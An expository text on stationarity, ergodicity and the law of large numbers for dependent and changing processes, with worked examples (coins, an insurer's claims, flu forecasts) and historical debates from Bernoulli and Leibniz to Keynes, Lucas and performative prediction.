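The effective sample size of a dependent series rested on the assumption that the correlation between two observations depends only on the time gap between them. Probabilists use several such assumptions, which differ in what must stay the same about the source. The central one, stationarity, extends the law of large numbers to dependent data. Stationarity alone does not guarantee that the average settles at the mean of the process, but stationarity and ergodicity together do. Even when a source meets both conditions, a forecaster cannot always learn the probabilities of the next observation.

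### What it means for a process to stay the same

A process is a sequence of random quantities X₁, X₂, X₃, …, together with the joint probabilities of their values. It is stationary if those probabilities do not depend on when one starts observing. If daily weather were stationary, a pattern of any length, such as a wet day followed by two dry ones, would be as likely in March as in October.

Statisticians often call this strict stationarity, to distinguish it from weak stationarity, which requires a constant mean and covariances that depend only on the time gap. Suppose that an observation is +1 or −1 with equal chances on odd days, that it comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 on even days, and that all days are independent. The mean, variance and covariances never change, so the process is weakly stationary. It isn't strictly stationary, because a value of 0.5 can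 occur only on an even day. A strictly stationary process with a finite variance is also weakly stationary, but independent draws from the Cauchy distribution are strictly and not weakly stationary, because that distribution has no mean.

I.i.d. data satisfy a much stronger condition than stationarity, and exchangeability lies between the two. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering the observations does not change their joint probability. The textbook chapter *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes* explains this by comparing a fair coin with a brass tack. The coin is known to land heads half the time, so its tosses are i.i.d. and earlier tosses don't help predict the next. Nobody knows how often the tack lands on its head. Each toss provides some information about that, and so about later tosses, so the tosses are not independent for the person watching. They are exchangeable,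 because every sequence of five tosses with three heads has the same probability. Once the tack's probability is known, the tosses become i.i.d.

Every exchangeable sequence is stationary, but a stationary sequence may not be exchangeable. For example, in a stationary sequence where each value keeps 0.9 of the previous value's deviation from the mean, neighboring observations are more strongly correlated than distant ones, so reordering the observations would change their joint distribution. Each process in the table below has one property fewer than the process above it.

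| Process | i.i.d. | Exchangeable | Strictly stationary | Weakly stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a fair coin | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tosses of a tack with an unknown probability | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Long-running series that keeps 0.9 of each deviation | no | no | yes | yes |
| ±1 on odd days, normal values on even days | no | no | no | yes |
| Random walk (each value is the last plus a random step) | no | no | no | no |

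### Birkhoff's theorem

In 1931 the American mathematician George Birkhoff proved a law of large numbers for stationary processes. If a stationary process has a finite mean, its running average converges with probability one. The theorem doesn't require independence or any condition on how fast the correlations fade. It also implies that the long-run frequency of every pattern converges, because scoring each day as 1 if the pattern starts on that day and 0 otherwise produces another stationary process.

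Keane's short proof in *The Essence of the Law of Large Numbers* shows what stationarity contributes. In a stationary sequence of zeros and ones where a one has probability p, let A be the highest level to which the running average keeps returning. A does not depend on where in the sequence one starts counting, so for any starting point and any small margin ε, the average of the observations that follow will rise above A − ε after a finite wait.

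Because the process is stationary, the chance of a long wait is the same from every starting point, so we can choose a length M that the wait exceeds with probability less than ε. Keane changes an observation to a one if the wait from it is longer than M, which raises the probability of a one by less than ε. The altered record then splits into blocks no longer than M, each with an average above A − ε, so the average of the whole altered record is near A or above it at every late time. Taking means shows that the mean of A is at most p + 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the mean of A is at most p.

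Swapping zeros and ones in the argument shows that the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning has a mean of at least p. This level cannot be above the highest one, so the two are equal with probability one, and the average converges.

### Picking a coin and tossing it forever

The average in Birkhoff's theorem need not converge to the mean of the process. Suppose a box contains two coins, one that lands heads 30 percent of the time and one that lands heads 70 percent of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. Before the pick, every toss has a 50 percent chance of heads, and the process is stationary and even exchangeable. But the share of heads converges to 30 or 70 percent, depending on the coin, and not to the mean of 50 percent.

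The formula for dependent data gives the same answer. Any two tosses have a correlation of 0.16, however far apart they are, because they come from the same coin. A record of any length therefore estimates 0.5 no more precisely than 1/0.16, or about six, independent tosses would.

A stationary process has the missing property, called ergodicity, if every invariant event has probability zero or one. An event is invariant if the time at which one starts observing doesn't affect whether it occurs. "The long-run share of heads is 0.7" is invariant because dropping the first thousand tosses doesn't change that share. In the coin example this event has probability one half, so the process isn't ergodic. In an ergodic process the limit of the running average cannot vary from one record to another, so it must equal the mean.

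Ergodicity doesn't require much randomness. The textbook chapter includes a process that starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and alternates forever. The first value determines all the others, yet the process is ergodic, and its long-run average is always 1/2. If the process instead repeats its first value forever, it is still stationary but not ergodic, because its long-run average is 0 or 1 depending on that value.

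The two coins are typical of stationary processes that are not ergodic. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, meaning that one ergodic process is selected at random and then runs forever. *The ergodic decomposition of asymptotically mean stationary random sources* (Schönhuth, 2008) traces this result to John von Neumann. An exchangeable sequence is the special case in which every process in the mixture is i.i.d.

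Whether the lack of ergodicity matters depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Someone who will keep betting on the same coin needs that coin's probability of heads, which they can soon estimate from the record. After seven heads in ten tosses, the odds are already 30 to 1 that it is the 0.7 coin. For this reason, Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, do not regard ergodicity as vital for prediction. Someone who wants to predict how the next coin out of the box will behave can't learn enough from the same record. It contains only one pick, so no number of tosses can show how often the person picking chooses the 0.7 coin, or whether the box holds other coins.

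A finite record may not show whether a process is ergodic either. Suppose that before each toss there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone swaps the coin for the other one. The process is now ergodic, and the share of heads eventually settles at 0.5. But 10,000 tosses have a 99 percent chance of containing no swap, and the record then looks just like one from the process without swaps. The correlation time τ is about 160,000, so a forecaster would need 16 million tosses to estimate the long-run share of heads as precisely as 100 independent tosses would. Ergodicity alone does not determine how fast averages converge. The online notebook *Ergodic Theory* notes that proofs of a definite rate usually need stronger assumptions, such as mixing, which means that events far apart in time are nearly independent.

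### Averages that settle without stationarity

Stationarity is sufficient for averages to converge, but it isn't necessary. For example, suppose a coin has an 80 percent chance of landing heads on weekdays and a 10 percent chance on weekends. With one toss a day, the process is not stationary, but the share of heads still converges to (5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1)/7 = 0.6.

That share is a poor forecast for any particular day. Someone who forecasts 0.6 every day has an average expected squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.14 for someone who uses the right probability for each day. A longer record doesn't narrow the gap. Keeping a separate share for each day of the week solves the problem because the pattern repeats.

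The exact condition for convergence is asymptotic mean stationarity. An event defined relative to a starting day, such as "heads today and tails tomorrow", has a probability for each starting day. The process is asymptotically mean stationary if, for every such event, the average of the first n of these probabilities converges as n grows. For the calendar coin, the probability of heads follows a weekly cycle, so its average converges to 0.6. The limits define a stationary process, called the stationary mean. For the coin, this is the process an observer would see if they began on a random day of the week.

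Gray and Kieffer (1980), in *Asymptotically Mean Stationary Measures*, established several necessary and sufficient conditions for the ergodic theorem. Kieffer and Rahe (1982), in *Pointwise ergodic theorem for transformations*, restate the main one: the long-run averages of all bounded measurements converge with probability one if and only if the process is asymptotically mean stationary. This covers the frequency of an event, which is the average of a measurement that is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Averages of unbounded measurements need further conditions to converge.

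Suppose the frequency of every event converges with probability one. The mean of an event's frequency over the first n starting days is the average of its probabilities on those days. Because a frequency always lies between 0 and 1, its mean converges when it does, so these averages converge, which is the definition of asymptotic mean stationarity. Conversely, suppose the process is asymptotically mean stationary. Whether the frequency converges doesn't depend on when one starts observing, so convergence is an invariant event. It therefore has the same probability on every starting day and under the stationary mean. By Birkhoff's theorem, that probability is one under the stationary mean, so it is also one for the original process.

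Schönhuth points out that people implicitly assume this condition whenever they expect relative frequencies from a real source to converge. A simple sequence that violates it starts with a single one, followed by two zeros, four ones, eight zeros, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The share of ones is 33.3 percent after 1,023 observations, 66.7 percent after 2,047, and 33.3 percent again after 4,095. It keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 because each completed block makes up about half of the record. Keane remarks that the running average of an arbitrary sequence changes less and less with each new observation but can keep oscillating, ever more slowly. Someone who watched this share only between the 2,000th and the 2,100th observation would see little change and could easily conclude that it had settled.

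A single average can still converge when the condition fails. Suppose the doubling blocks alternate between ordinary tosses of a fair coin and a strict sequence of heads, tails, heads, tails. The share of heads settles at 1/2 because it is 1/2 in both kinds of block. The frequency of two heads in a row is 1/4 in one kind of block and zero in the other, so the overall frequency keeps swinging between 1/12 and 1/6. A forecaster can therefore use the record to estimate the share of heads, but not to predict the next toss from the last.

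### Why a long record may not be enough to forecast

A long enough record of a stationary ergodic sequence of zeros and ones gives the frequency of every pattern, but a forecaster needs the probability of the next observation given everything so far. In the mid-1970s the information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether a single method could estimate that probability for every such process, with an error that shrinks to zero with probability one.

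David Bailey showed in his 1976 thesis that no forecasting method is eventually accurate on every stationary ergodic sequence. According to Morvai and Weiss (2007), in *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series*, interest in the problem revived in the late 1980s, when Boris Ryabko found a simpler argument. Györfi and colleagues wrote out that argument in full. They proved that for any forecasting method, there is a stationary ergodic sequence of zeros and ones on which, with probability at least 1/8, the method's forecast is off by 1/4 or more infinitely often.

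Ryabko's construction can be pictured as a climber on an endless ladder. The climber always goes from rung 0 to rung 1 and then to rung 2. From rung 2 or any higher rung, the climber either goes up one rung or falls back to rung 0, with equal chances. The forecaster sees only the label of the current rung. Rungs 0 and 1 are labeled 0, and the even rungs from 2 upward are labeled 1. Whoever sets up the process chooses the labels of the odd rungs from 3 upward before the climb begins, so as to defeat one particular forecasting method.

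When the climber first reaches rung 10, it has never been on rung 11, so nothing in the record depends on rung 11's label. If the climber falls, the next label is 0. If it goes up, the next label is that of rung 11. The true probability that the next label is 1 is therefore 1/2 if rung 11 is labeled 1, and 0 if it is labeled 0. If the method gives a probability below 1/4, it is off by more than 1/4 when rung 11 is labeled 1. If it gives 1/4 or more, it is off by at least 1/4 when rung 11 is labeled 0.

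The method's prediction depends on the path the climber took to rung 10, so the person choosing the labels picks the one that makes the method wrong more often. Györfi and colleagues consider only records that start on rung 0, which account for a quarter of all cases. In these records the method errs at each even rung at least half the time, so its overall probability of error at each even rung is at least 1/8. It follows that, with probability at least 1/8, the method errs at infinitely many even rungs. A different method might do well on this ladder, but there is another ladder on which it fails.

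The frequency of every fixed pattern still converges, by Birkhoff's theorem, but the forecaster keeps meeting situations that are not in the record. Györfi and colleagues prove a similar result for a process with infinitely many possible values, in which the next value depends only on the current one. Whenever the process reaches a new value, the forecaster has no earlier case to consult.

These situations become rarer with time. The climber takes about 1,000 steps to reach rung 10 for the first time and about a million to reach rung 20. Weaker guarantees are therefore possible, and Morvai and Weiss survey several. For every stationary ergodic sequence of zeros and ones, some methods make a large error at step n ever less probable as n grows. The same methods can also make the average error over all steps so far converge to zero with probability one. Occasional large errors may still recur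 forever, so these guarantees differ from Cover's requirement much as the weak law differs from the strong law.

A forecaster can also choose when to forecast. One of Morvai's methods forecasts only when the whole recent record repeats an earlier stretch, and its errors at those moments converge to zero. But for any sequence with lasting randomness, the intervals between these moments grow impractically fast, like a tower of exponents with another level for each new forecast. For a somewhat smaller class of processes, Morvai and Weiss found moments that come much sooner, though the intervals may still grow exponentially.

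Finally, a simple method succeeds at all times if we assume that the distant past has little influence on the next observation, in a precise sense that includes every process with a fixed length of memory. The method finds the longest recent pattern that has occurred often enough before and uses the share of ones that followed it as its estimate. With the settings for which Morvai and Weiss state the theorem, the method uses only the last observation until the record reaches 1,048,576 observations, and only the last two until it reaches about a billion. Other settings may work better in practice, but the theorem guarantees success only in the limit.

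Cover also asked whether a forecaster can estimate the probability of tomorrow's observation ever more accurately by looking further and further into the past. Donald Ornstein showed in 1978 that this is possible for every stationary ergodic sequence of zeros and ones. Here the situation stays the same as evidence about it accumulates, whereas in ordinary forecasting each new observation also creates a new situation.

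### The "ergodic axiom" in economics

Economists have argued for decades about whether economics assumes ergodicity, and whether it should. The idea came from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann used it to equate a system's average over time with its average over all the states it could be in. *From the Ergodic Hypothesis in Physics to the Ergodic Axiom in Economics* (Kirstein, 2015) traces the term from Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs to the economist Paul Samuelson.

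In *What classical and neoclassical monetary theory really was*, Samuelson (1968) used "ergodic hypothesis" for the belief that an economy has one long-run equilibrium, whatever its starting point. In his example, half the people are men and half are women, and each group spends three quarters of its money on its own products and a quarter on the other's. Both groups start with $100, and then the women receive another $100. The women's holdings fall from $200 to $175 and then $162.50, while the men's rise from $100 to $125 and then $137.50, and both approach $150. If each group bought only its own products, the women would keep the extra $100 forever, so the starting point would always matter. Samuelson wrote that models like that take economics out of science and into "the realm of genuine history".

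Paul Davidson, an American economist who followed John Maynard Keynes in stressing how little people know about the future, criticized this passage. In *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he wrote that Samuelson had required economists to impose the ergodic hypothesis if they wanted to be scientific. Davidson argued that an ergodic economy has a predetermined future, whose probabilities anyone can work out from enough past data. He held that the real economy is non-ergodic because people's decisions create the future, so past frequencies are no guide to it. He took this to be what Keynes meant by uncertainty, and used it to explain why people hold money and sign contracts fixed in money, which protect them against a future they cannot calculate.

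Samuelson's text is milder than this. He recalls, with some irony, what economic theorists of the 1930s hoped for. In a footnote he concedes that when they were being more realistic, they used models in which history matters, since "Spain would never be the same after Columbus".

The larger problem is the link between ergodicity and knowledge. Davidson, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Classifying Decision-making Environments* (2013), defines an ergodic process as one in which averages of past observations cannot persistently differ from averages of future ones. The two coins satisfy that definition, since a coin that has landed heads 70 percent of the time will go on doing so, but they are not ergodic in the mathematical sense. O'Donnell (2014), in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty*, accuses Davidson of using two conflicting definitions of the word.

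The passage also treats non-stationarity as sufficient for non-ergodicity. Rosser (2015), in *Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty*, objects that a non-stationary series may be ergodic. The calendar coin is an example if we extend "ergodic", as Schönhuth does, to processes whose stationary mean is ergodic. Rosser's example of a stationary series that is not ergodic is a cycle that repeats forever. This fits the mathematical definition less well, because the alternating zeros and ones are also a cycle but are ergodic.

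So whether a process is ergodic does not determine whether its future can be known. A forecaster can learn the probabilities of a coin from the box, even though that process is not ergodic, but cannot reliably learn those of Ryabko's ladder, which is ergodic. Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts (2016), in *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, add that chaotic systems can be ergodic and fully deterministic yet unpredictable because of tiny differences in their starting points. They also call it a misuse of language to describe the outcome of a random process as predetermined.

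O'Donnell's other main objection is that nobody could find out whether the economy is ergodic, since ergodicity concerns infinitely long records. On this view, Keynes rejected the assumption that people have perfect knowledge, and we need not settle what kind of process the economy is. Davidson replied that by the same reasoning astronomers could not know whether they were dealing with an ergodic system, yet they predict eclipses to the minute. Olesen (2016), in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?*, reviews this exchange and finds much of O'Donnell's criticism sensible, though in places excessive.

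The eclipse is a poor example for Davidson's case because astronomers predict eclipses from the laws of motion and the present positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun, with little use of long-run averages. A lone planet circling a star stays on the same orbit forever, so its motion is not ergodic over the set of possible orbits, yet it is highly predictable.

Davidson's concern can be stated without the word "ergodic". In *A rejoinder to O'Donnell's critique of the ergodic/nonergodic explanation* (2015), he held only that some economic decisions, such as large investments, have payoffs whose odds no one can calculate. Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts would express this as a distinction between randomness that follows a probability distribution and randomness that follows none. Keynes, who never used the term "ergodic", expressed the concern in 1939 when he criticized the statistical models of the Dutch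 economist Jan Tinbergen. He objected that economic data are not homogeneous over time, which is an objection to assuming stationarity.

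## What an average estimates when the process changes

Leibniz raised a similar objection in 1703, more than two centuries before Keynes. Bernoulli's theorem concerns an urn whose contents never change, and Leibniz doubted that causes of death are as constant. A version of the law of large numbers still holds for a process that changes, but the average of the observations settles near the average of the process's past means, which may be far from its next mean.

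### New diseases

In October 1703 Bernoulli described his theorem to Leibniz and explained how he hoped to use it. We can't count the ways a man of 20 might die before a man of 60, as we can count the ways to roll a seven, but we can observe many such pairs and infer the odds from them. In his book, Bernoulli similarly infers the odds for a man called Titius from 300 men who resembled him.

In *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*, Leibniz and Bernoulli argued about this kind of inference over the following year. Leibniz held that a finite number of observations cannot settle anything that depends on infinitely many circumstances. He argued that new diseases keep appearing, so records of past deaths, however many, set no limits on how people may die later. He compared the problem to tracing a comet's path. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so an astronomer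 who infers the path from a few sightings must assume that it is a simple curve. Beeley (2025), in *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi*, connects these doubts with Leibniz's experience as a lawyer and diplomat, which had taught him that two cases rarely share the same circumstances.

Bernoulli replied in April 1704 that the ratio of two infinite numbers can be finite, and that one can approximate it by observation as closely as practice requires. He accepted the point about curves, and admitted that a conjecture about a comet would be flimsy unless one assumed a simple path. He also accepted that diseases may multiply over time, so that people must make new observations. Anyone who used the death records of London and Paris to work out how long people lived before the biblical Flood would get a badly wrong answer. In his book, Bernoulli gave the same answer for the urn. If the number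 of pebbles varies, one must sometimes start drawing again.

Leibniz conceded that an estimate from experience, though never perfect, is useful and sufficient in practice. Ten years later he wrote that people should rely on experience when they cannot calculate a probability in advance, and gave the nearly equal numbers of boys and girls as an example. *Quelques échanges*, the annotated French edition (Bernoulli and Leibniz, 2006), calls Leibniz's remark about new diseases very judicious because Bernoulli's method is valid only in a stationary setting. It adds that Bernoulli makes the same point in his reply.

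Starting again has a drawback that Bernoulli did not discuss. With his urn, it takes about 6,500 draws to reduce the chance of an error above 1/50 to one in a thousand. If somebody changes the pebbles after every 1,000 draws, an estimate based on any one mixture has a standard error of at least 1.5 percentage points. The forecaster can avoid the bias from old draws only by accepting more noise, and so has to choose how much of the past to use.

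### The law for a changing mean

Poisson tried to extend Bernoulli's theorem to events whose chances vary. In *Formules relatives aux probabilités qui dépendent de très grands nombres* (1836), he remarked that the theorem tacitly assumes the same chance in past and future trials, although chances usually vary in an unknown and irregular way. His treatise *The Law of Large Numbers*, published the following year, distinguishes what a record shows about its own trials from what it shows about later ones.

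Suppose the event has chance p₁ in trial 1, p₂ in trial 2, and so on. In a long series, the share of trials in which the event occurs is very probably close to the average of these chances. This result describes only the trials already made. Using this share to predict a new series also requires the average chance to be about the same in both series.

Poisson gave a condition under which it is. At each trial, one of several possible causes operates. Cause i comes up with probability γᵢ and gives the event a chance cᵢ. If none of these numbers changes, the average chance in any long series is close to

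γ = γ₁c₁ + γ₂c₂ + γ₃c₃ + …

For example, if someone picks a coin afresh before every toss from the box with a 30 percent coin and a 70 percent coin, the share of heads approaches 50 percent in every long series. Poisson regarded such stability as the natural state of things, like a body at rest that stays put until an outside cause moves it. If two long series gave notably different shares, he inferred that the causes had probably changed in between.

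In 1855 Bienaymé, the French statistician who had first published Chebyshev's inequality, argued in *Sur un principe que M. Poisson avait cru découvrir* that Poisson's law did not exist. He reasoned that if every trial draws its cause afresh from the same set, the event has the same probability γ at every trial, so Poisson had merely proved Bernoulli's theorem again. He wrote that large numbers cannot remove the need for constant causes.

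He was right about the fixed set of causes, and Poisson had noted that this case reduces to Bernoulli's. But the result about arbitrary chances p₁, p₂, p₃, … is more general, and later mathematicians built on it. Bingham (2021) reports in *The Life, Work and Legacy of P. L. Chebyshev* that Chebyshev, following Poisson, published a weak law for varying chances in 1846 and assumed independence without stating it.

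Shalizi's covariance condition for dependent data also covers changing means. Let μₜ be the mean of the observation at time t, mₙ the average of the first n means, and Vₙ the sum of all n² covariances among the first n observations. If Vₙ grows more slowly than n², the difference between the sample average and mₙ converges to zero.

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the sample average has mean mₙ. Its expected squared distance from mₙ is therefore its variance, Vₙ/n². This variance goes to zero, so the weak law follows from Chebyshev's inequality as before.

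This argument does not require stationarity. The variances may change, as long as they do not grow too fast, and mₙ need not converge. Suppose a coin's chance of heads alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 in doubling blocks, like those in the earlier sequence of zeros and ones. Then mₙ swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, while the difference between the share of heads and mₙ shrinks toward zero.

The condition on the covariances is sufficient but not necessary. In Shalizi's counterexample, the observation at time t is usually zero, but it jumps to ±t^1.5 with probability 1/t². The infinite record contains fewer than two jumps on average, so the sample average converges to zero. Yet Vₙ is n(n + 1)/2, which grows as fast as n², because the possible jumps are large.

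The theorem changes the earlier decomposition of a forecast's error. If the next observation is independent of the past ones, the expected squared error from forecasting it with the sample average is

variance of the next observation + (μₙ₊₁ − mₙ)² + Vₙ/n².

The law of large numbers guarantees only that the last term shrinks as the record gets longer. The middle term is the squared bias caused by changes in the mean, and it may grow or shrink depending on how the mean moves.

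### An insurer with rising claims

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 one-year policies every year. The chance that a policy leads to a claim is 2.0 percent in the first year and rises by 0.4 percentage points a year, reaching 5.6 percent in the tenth. If the insurer pools all ten years, it should find about 3,800 claims on 100,000 policies, a rate of 3.8 percent. The standard error is 0.06 points, so the 95 percent margin of error is 0.12 points either way.

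Next year's rate is 6.0 percent, 2.2 points or about 36 standard errors above the estimate. An insurer that sets its premium to cover 380 claims per 10,000 policies will pay about 600. The margin is calculated correctly, because 3.8 percent is the average rate over the ten years, but the insurer is wrong to treat that average as a forecast.

| Record | Expected estimate | 95% margin | Shortfall against next year's 6.0% |
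|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, 1,000 policies a year | 3.8% | 0.37 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 years, 10,000 policies a year | 3.8% | 0.12 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 years, 1,000,000 policies a year | 3.8% | 0.01 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 years, 10,000 policies a year, the first ten at 2.0% | 2.9% | 0.07 points | 3.1 points |

Adding more policies per year narrows the interval around 3.8 percent but does not move it toward 6.0 percent. Adding ten more years of old records also narrows the interval, but moves it further from 6.0 percent.

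If the mean rises steadily by b a year, the average of the past n annual means has a bias of b(n + 1)/2 below next year's mean. With b at 0.4 points, the bias is 2.2 points after ten years and would be 4.2 points after twenty. Adding years to the average therefore increases the bias almost in proportion to the number of years.

If the insurer used the latest year alone, its estimate would average 5.6 percent, with a standard error of 0.23 points, and would typically miss by 0.46 points. It could instead fit a straight line to the ten yearly rates and extend it by one year. That forecast averages 6.0 percent, with a standard error of about 0.15 points. In this case a longer record would improve the forecast, because the model includes the change.

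The line forecasts well only if the trend continues. If the rate instead stays at 5.6 percent, the line typically misses by 0.43 points and the latest year's rate by only 0.23. The ten years of claims fit both futures equally well. As Leibniz argued about curves, the record does not determine which extension of it is right. The forecaster has to supply an assumption, as Bernoulli admitted about the comet.

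### Kinds of change

The effect of a longer record depends on how the mean changes. For five patterns in an insurer's claim rate, the table shows the typical gap (root mean square) between the average of all past rates and the next rate. These figures are for an insurer with so many policies that chance variation in the claims is negligible.

| Kind of change | Claim rate | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 40 years |
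|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | Rises by 0.1 points a year | 0.55 points | 2.05 points |
| Season | 2% every summer, 6% every winter | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Level shift | 2% for the first five years, 6% from then on | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Switching between regimes | 2% or 6%, with a one-in-ten chance each year of changing to the other | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Random drift | Goes up or down by 0.2 points each year, at random | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

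The insurer can deal with a season as with the coin that followed a weekly cycle, by keeping separate averages for summer and winter.

After a level shift, a longer record reduces the bias of the overall average, but slowly. The five old years stay in the record, so their weight falls only in inverse proportion to its length. The gap takes 200 years to fall to 0.1 points. An insurer who knew the date of the shift could drop the old years and remove the bias immediately.

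The switching process is stationary if its starting regime is random, and its long-run average of 4 percent is a good estimate of its mean. That average is a poor forecast for next year because the current regime will probably last. If this year's rate is 6 percent, next year's expected rate is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6 percent, and if this year's is 2 percent, next year's is 2.4. Either way, the long-run average is 1.6 points from next year's expected rate. A long record is still useful because it shows what the regimes are and how often they change.

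Bienaymé found in 1839 that persistent causes reduce what is now called the effective sample size. If one cause governs three or four trials in a row before another replaces it, the errors of the average can be twice as large as Bernoulli's formula gives, in which case four times as many observations are needed for the same precision.

Bienaymé used this to explain why rainfall averages take so long to settle. A physician at Poitiers, in western France, had sent ten years of measurements to a collector of weather statistics, and from these people classed Poitiers among the places where most rain falls in summer. Bienaymé later read the physician's manuscript, which covered 40 years and put the peak in autumn. He thought it would take another 40 or 80 years to confirm this. In his view, the causes of rain persist for years at a time, so ten years contain too few independent samples. But the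 two records would also disagree if the climate of Poitiers had changed, and we cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

Under random drift, unlike switching, the rate has no fixed level to return to. It follows a random walk, and the gap between its past average and its next value grows roughly as the square root of the length of the record. At any record length, the latest rate is a better forecast than the average, and its typical error is 0.2 points.

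### Changing inputs and changing links

Many forecasts use inputs. For example, an insurer that knows its customers' ages can estimate a claim rate for each age group. Poisson called a cause unchanged if it is as probable as before and gives the event the same chance as before. Either of these can change without the other, which suggests two ways in which such a forecast can fail.

Suppose that an insurer's drivers under 25 have a claim rate of 10 percent and its older drivers 2 percent, and that a fifth of its customers are under 25. The overall rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. The next year the insurer advertises at universities, and half its customers are now under 25. The overall rate rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.0 percent, although the rate within each age group stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes while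 the link between inputs and outcome does not.

Suppose instead that the mix of customers stays the same, but older drivers start using their phones at the wheel and their claim rate rises to 5 percent. The overall rate is again 6.0 percent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5). This is concept shift, a change in the link between inputs and outcome.

A forecast of 3.6 percent is equally wrong in both cases, but the insurer can correct it with old data only under covariate shift. It can weight its old estimates for the two age groups by the new mix, which gives the correct rate of 6.0 percent. More old data would make the two group estimates more precise. Under concept shift, reweighting gives 3.6 percent again because the mix has not changed, and the forecast is still wrong because the old rate for older drivers is out of date.

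The insurer can detect covariate shift before any claims arrive, because it knows its customers' ages when it sells the policies, but it can detect a change in how people drive only from the claims.

Covariate shift can do more damage when the forecaster has fitted the wrong kind of model. Suppose a power company forecasts electricity demand from temperature by fitting a straight line to winter data, when demand falls as the weather gets warmer because people turn down their heating. On a hot summer day, the line gives a very low forecast, but demand is high because people switch on air conditioning. The relationship between temperature and demand is the same all year, but it is a curve, and the winter data cover only one side of it. Data from more winters would make the estimate of the line's slope more precise but would not fix the summer forecast. Concept shift would spoil the forecast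 even in winter, for example if many households replaced gas boilers with electric heat pumps, so that the same cold day required much more electricity.

### Keynes and Tinbergen

Tinbergen's work raised the question of whether such links stay fixed in an economy. In 1939 the League of Nations published his statistical study of business cycles, which used regression to measure how strongly factors such as profits affected investment. Keynes reviewed it that year and argued that the method's results could be trusted only if the investigator already knew all the significant causes, the causes were independent of one another, and their effects were linear.

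Keynes thought the most important condition for extending the results beyond the data was that the environment, apart from the factors under study, be "uniform and homogeneous over a period of time" (quoted in Schlicht, *Macroeconomic Confusion*). In the terms used above, there had to be no concept shift. He thought Tinbergen had done very little to establish this, and suggested dividing the record into shorter periods and fitting the relation to each. Reasonably similar results would give some ground for projecting them forward, though no certainty that the conditions would last.

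Tinbergen replied in 1940 that he only partly agreed with Keynes's conditions. He defended cautious extrapolation, arguing that the structure of an economy often changes little in the near future. The two positions are closer than their tone suggests, because Keynes's test can reveal past changes and Tinbergen's assumption limits how far ahead one needs to look. Neither protects a forecaster against a change that begins after the record ends, such as the one the Second World War had just caused.

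Answering Tinbergen's reply, Keynes praised his frankness and care but was not yet persuaded that this "statistical alchemy" was ready to become a branch of science. He added that Newton, Boyle and Locke had all played with alchemy, and concluded, "So let him continue." Economists continued this work, and by the 1960s governments were using large statistical models in Tinbergen's tradition to choose policies.

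### Change that policies and forecasts cause

In the examples so far, the process would have changed regardless of what the forecaster did. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that a policy based on a statistical relation can itself change the relation. The relation reflects how people make decisions, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do, and a new policy changes those expectations.

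The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation matches people's expectations, and falls by half a percentage point for each point inflation exceeds them. For decades inflation varies unpredictably around 2 percent, and people expect 2 percent. In the data, unemployment averages 5 percent when inflation is 2 percent and 4 percent when inflation is 4 percent. A government that wants 4 percent unemployment therefore holds inflation at 4 percent. At first the policy works, but once people expect 4 percent inflation, unemployment goes back to 5 percent.

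A longer record from before the policy would have given a more precise estimate of the old relation, but it would not have revealed the problem, because expectations never changed in that period. Lucas concluded that a model's good fit to past data is no evidence that it can compare policies. But in the closing passage, which Wikipedia reproduces, he added that for short-term forecasting his argument was "of only occasional significance". While the old policy lasts, expectations do not change and the relation still holds.

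Investors can weaken a pattern by trading on it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 company characteristics that published studies had found to predict share returns. For each one, they calculated the return from buying shares with high predicted returns and selling those with low ones. They compared this return over the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication. On average, returns were 26 percent lower in the second period and 58 percent lower in the third than in the first.

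So a strategy that earned 1 percent a month in the original data would have earned about 0.74 percent between the end of that data and publication, and 0.42 percent afterwards. McLean and Pontiff treat the first fall, of 26 percent, as an upper limit on the effect of lucky findings, since researchers tend to publish the patterns that look strongest in their own sample. This selection bias means the pattern was never as strong as it looked. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 points to investors trading on the published studies, which is a real change in the process. An investor who pooled all three periods would overestimate future returns for both reasons.

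*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of forecasts that influence what they forecast, in which the distribution of the data depends on the forecasting rule in use. Suppose a health agency forecasts weekly flu cases. If it forecast no cases, there would be 1,000 on average, and for every two cases it forecasts, people take precautions that prevent one. A forecast of F cases therefore leads to 1,000 − 0.5F cases on average.

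The agency's records come from a time before it published forecasts, so it begins by forecasting 1,000 cases. Only 500 occur. It forecasts 500 for the next week and gets 750, then forecasts 750 and gets 625. If it keeps forecasting the latest result, its forecasts approach 667, the only forecast that matches the number of cases that follow it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. They prove that repeated refitting approaches a stable point if the forecast affects the data weakly enough and the measure of error is well-behaved enough. When the forecast is a single number and the measure is squared error, the number of cases must change by less than the forecast does.

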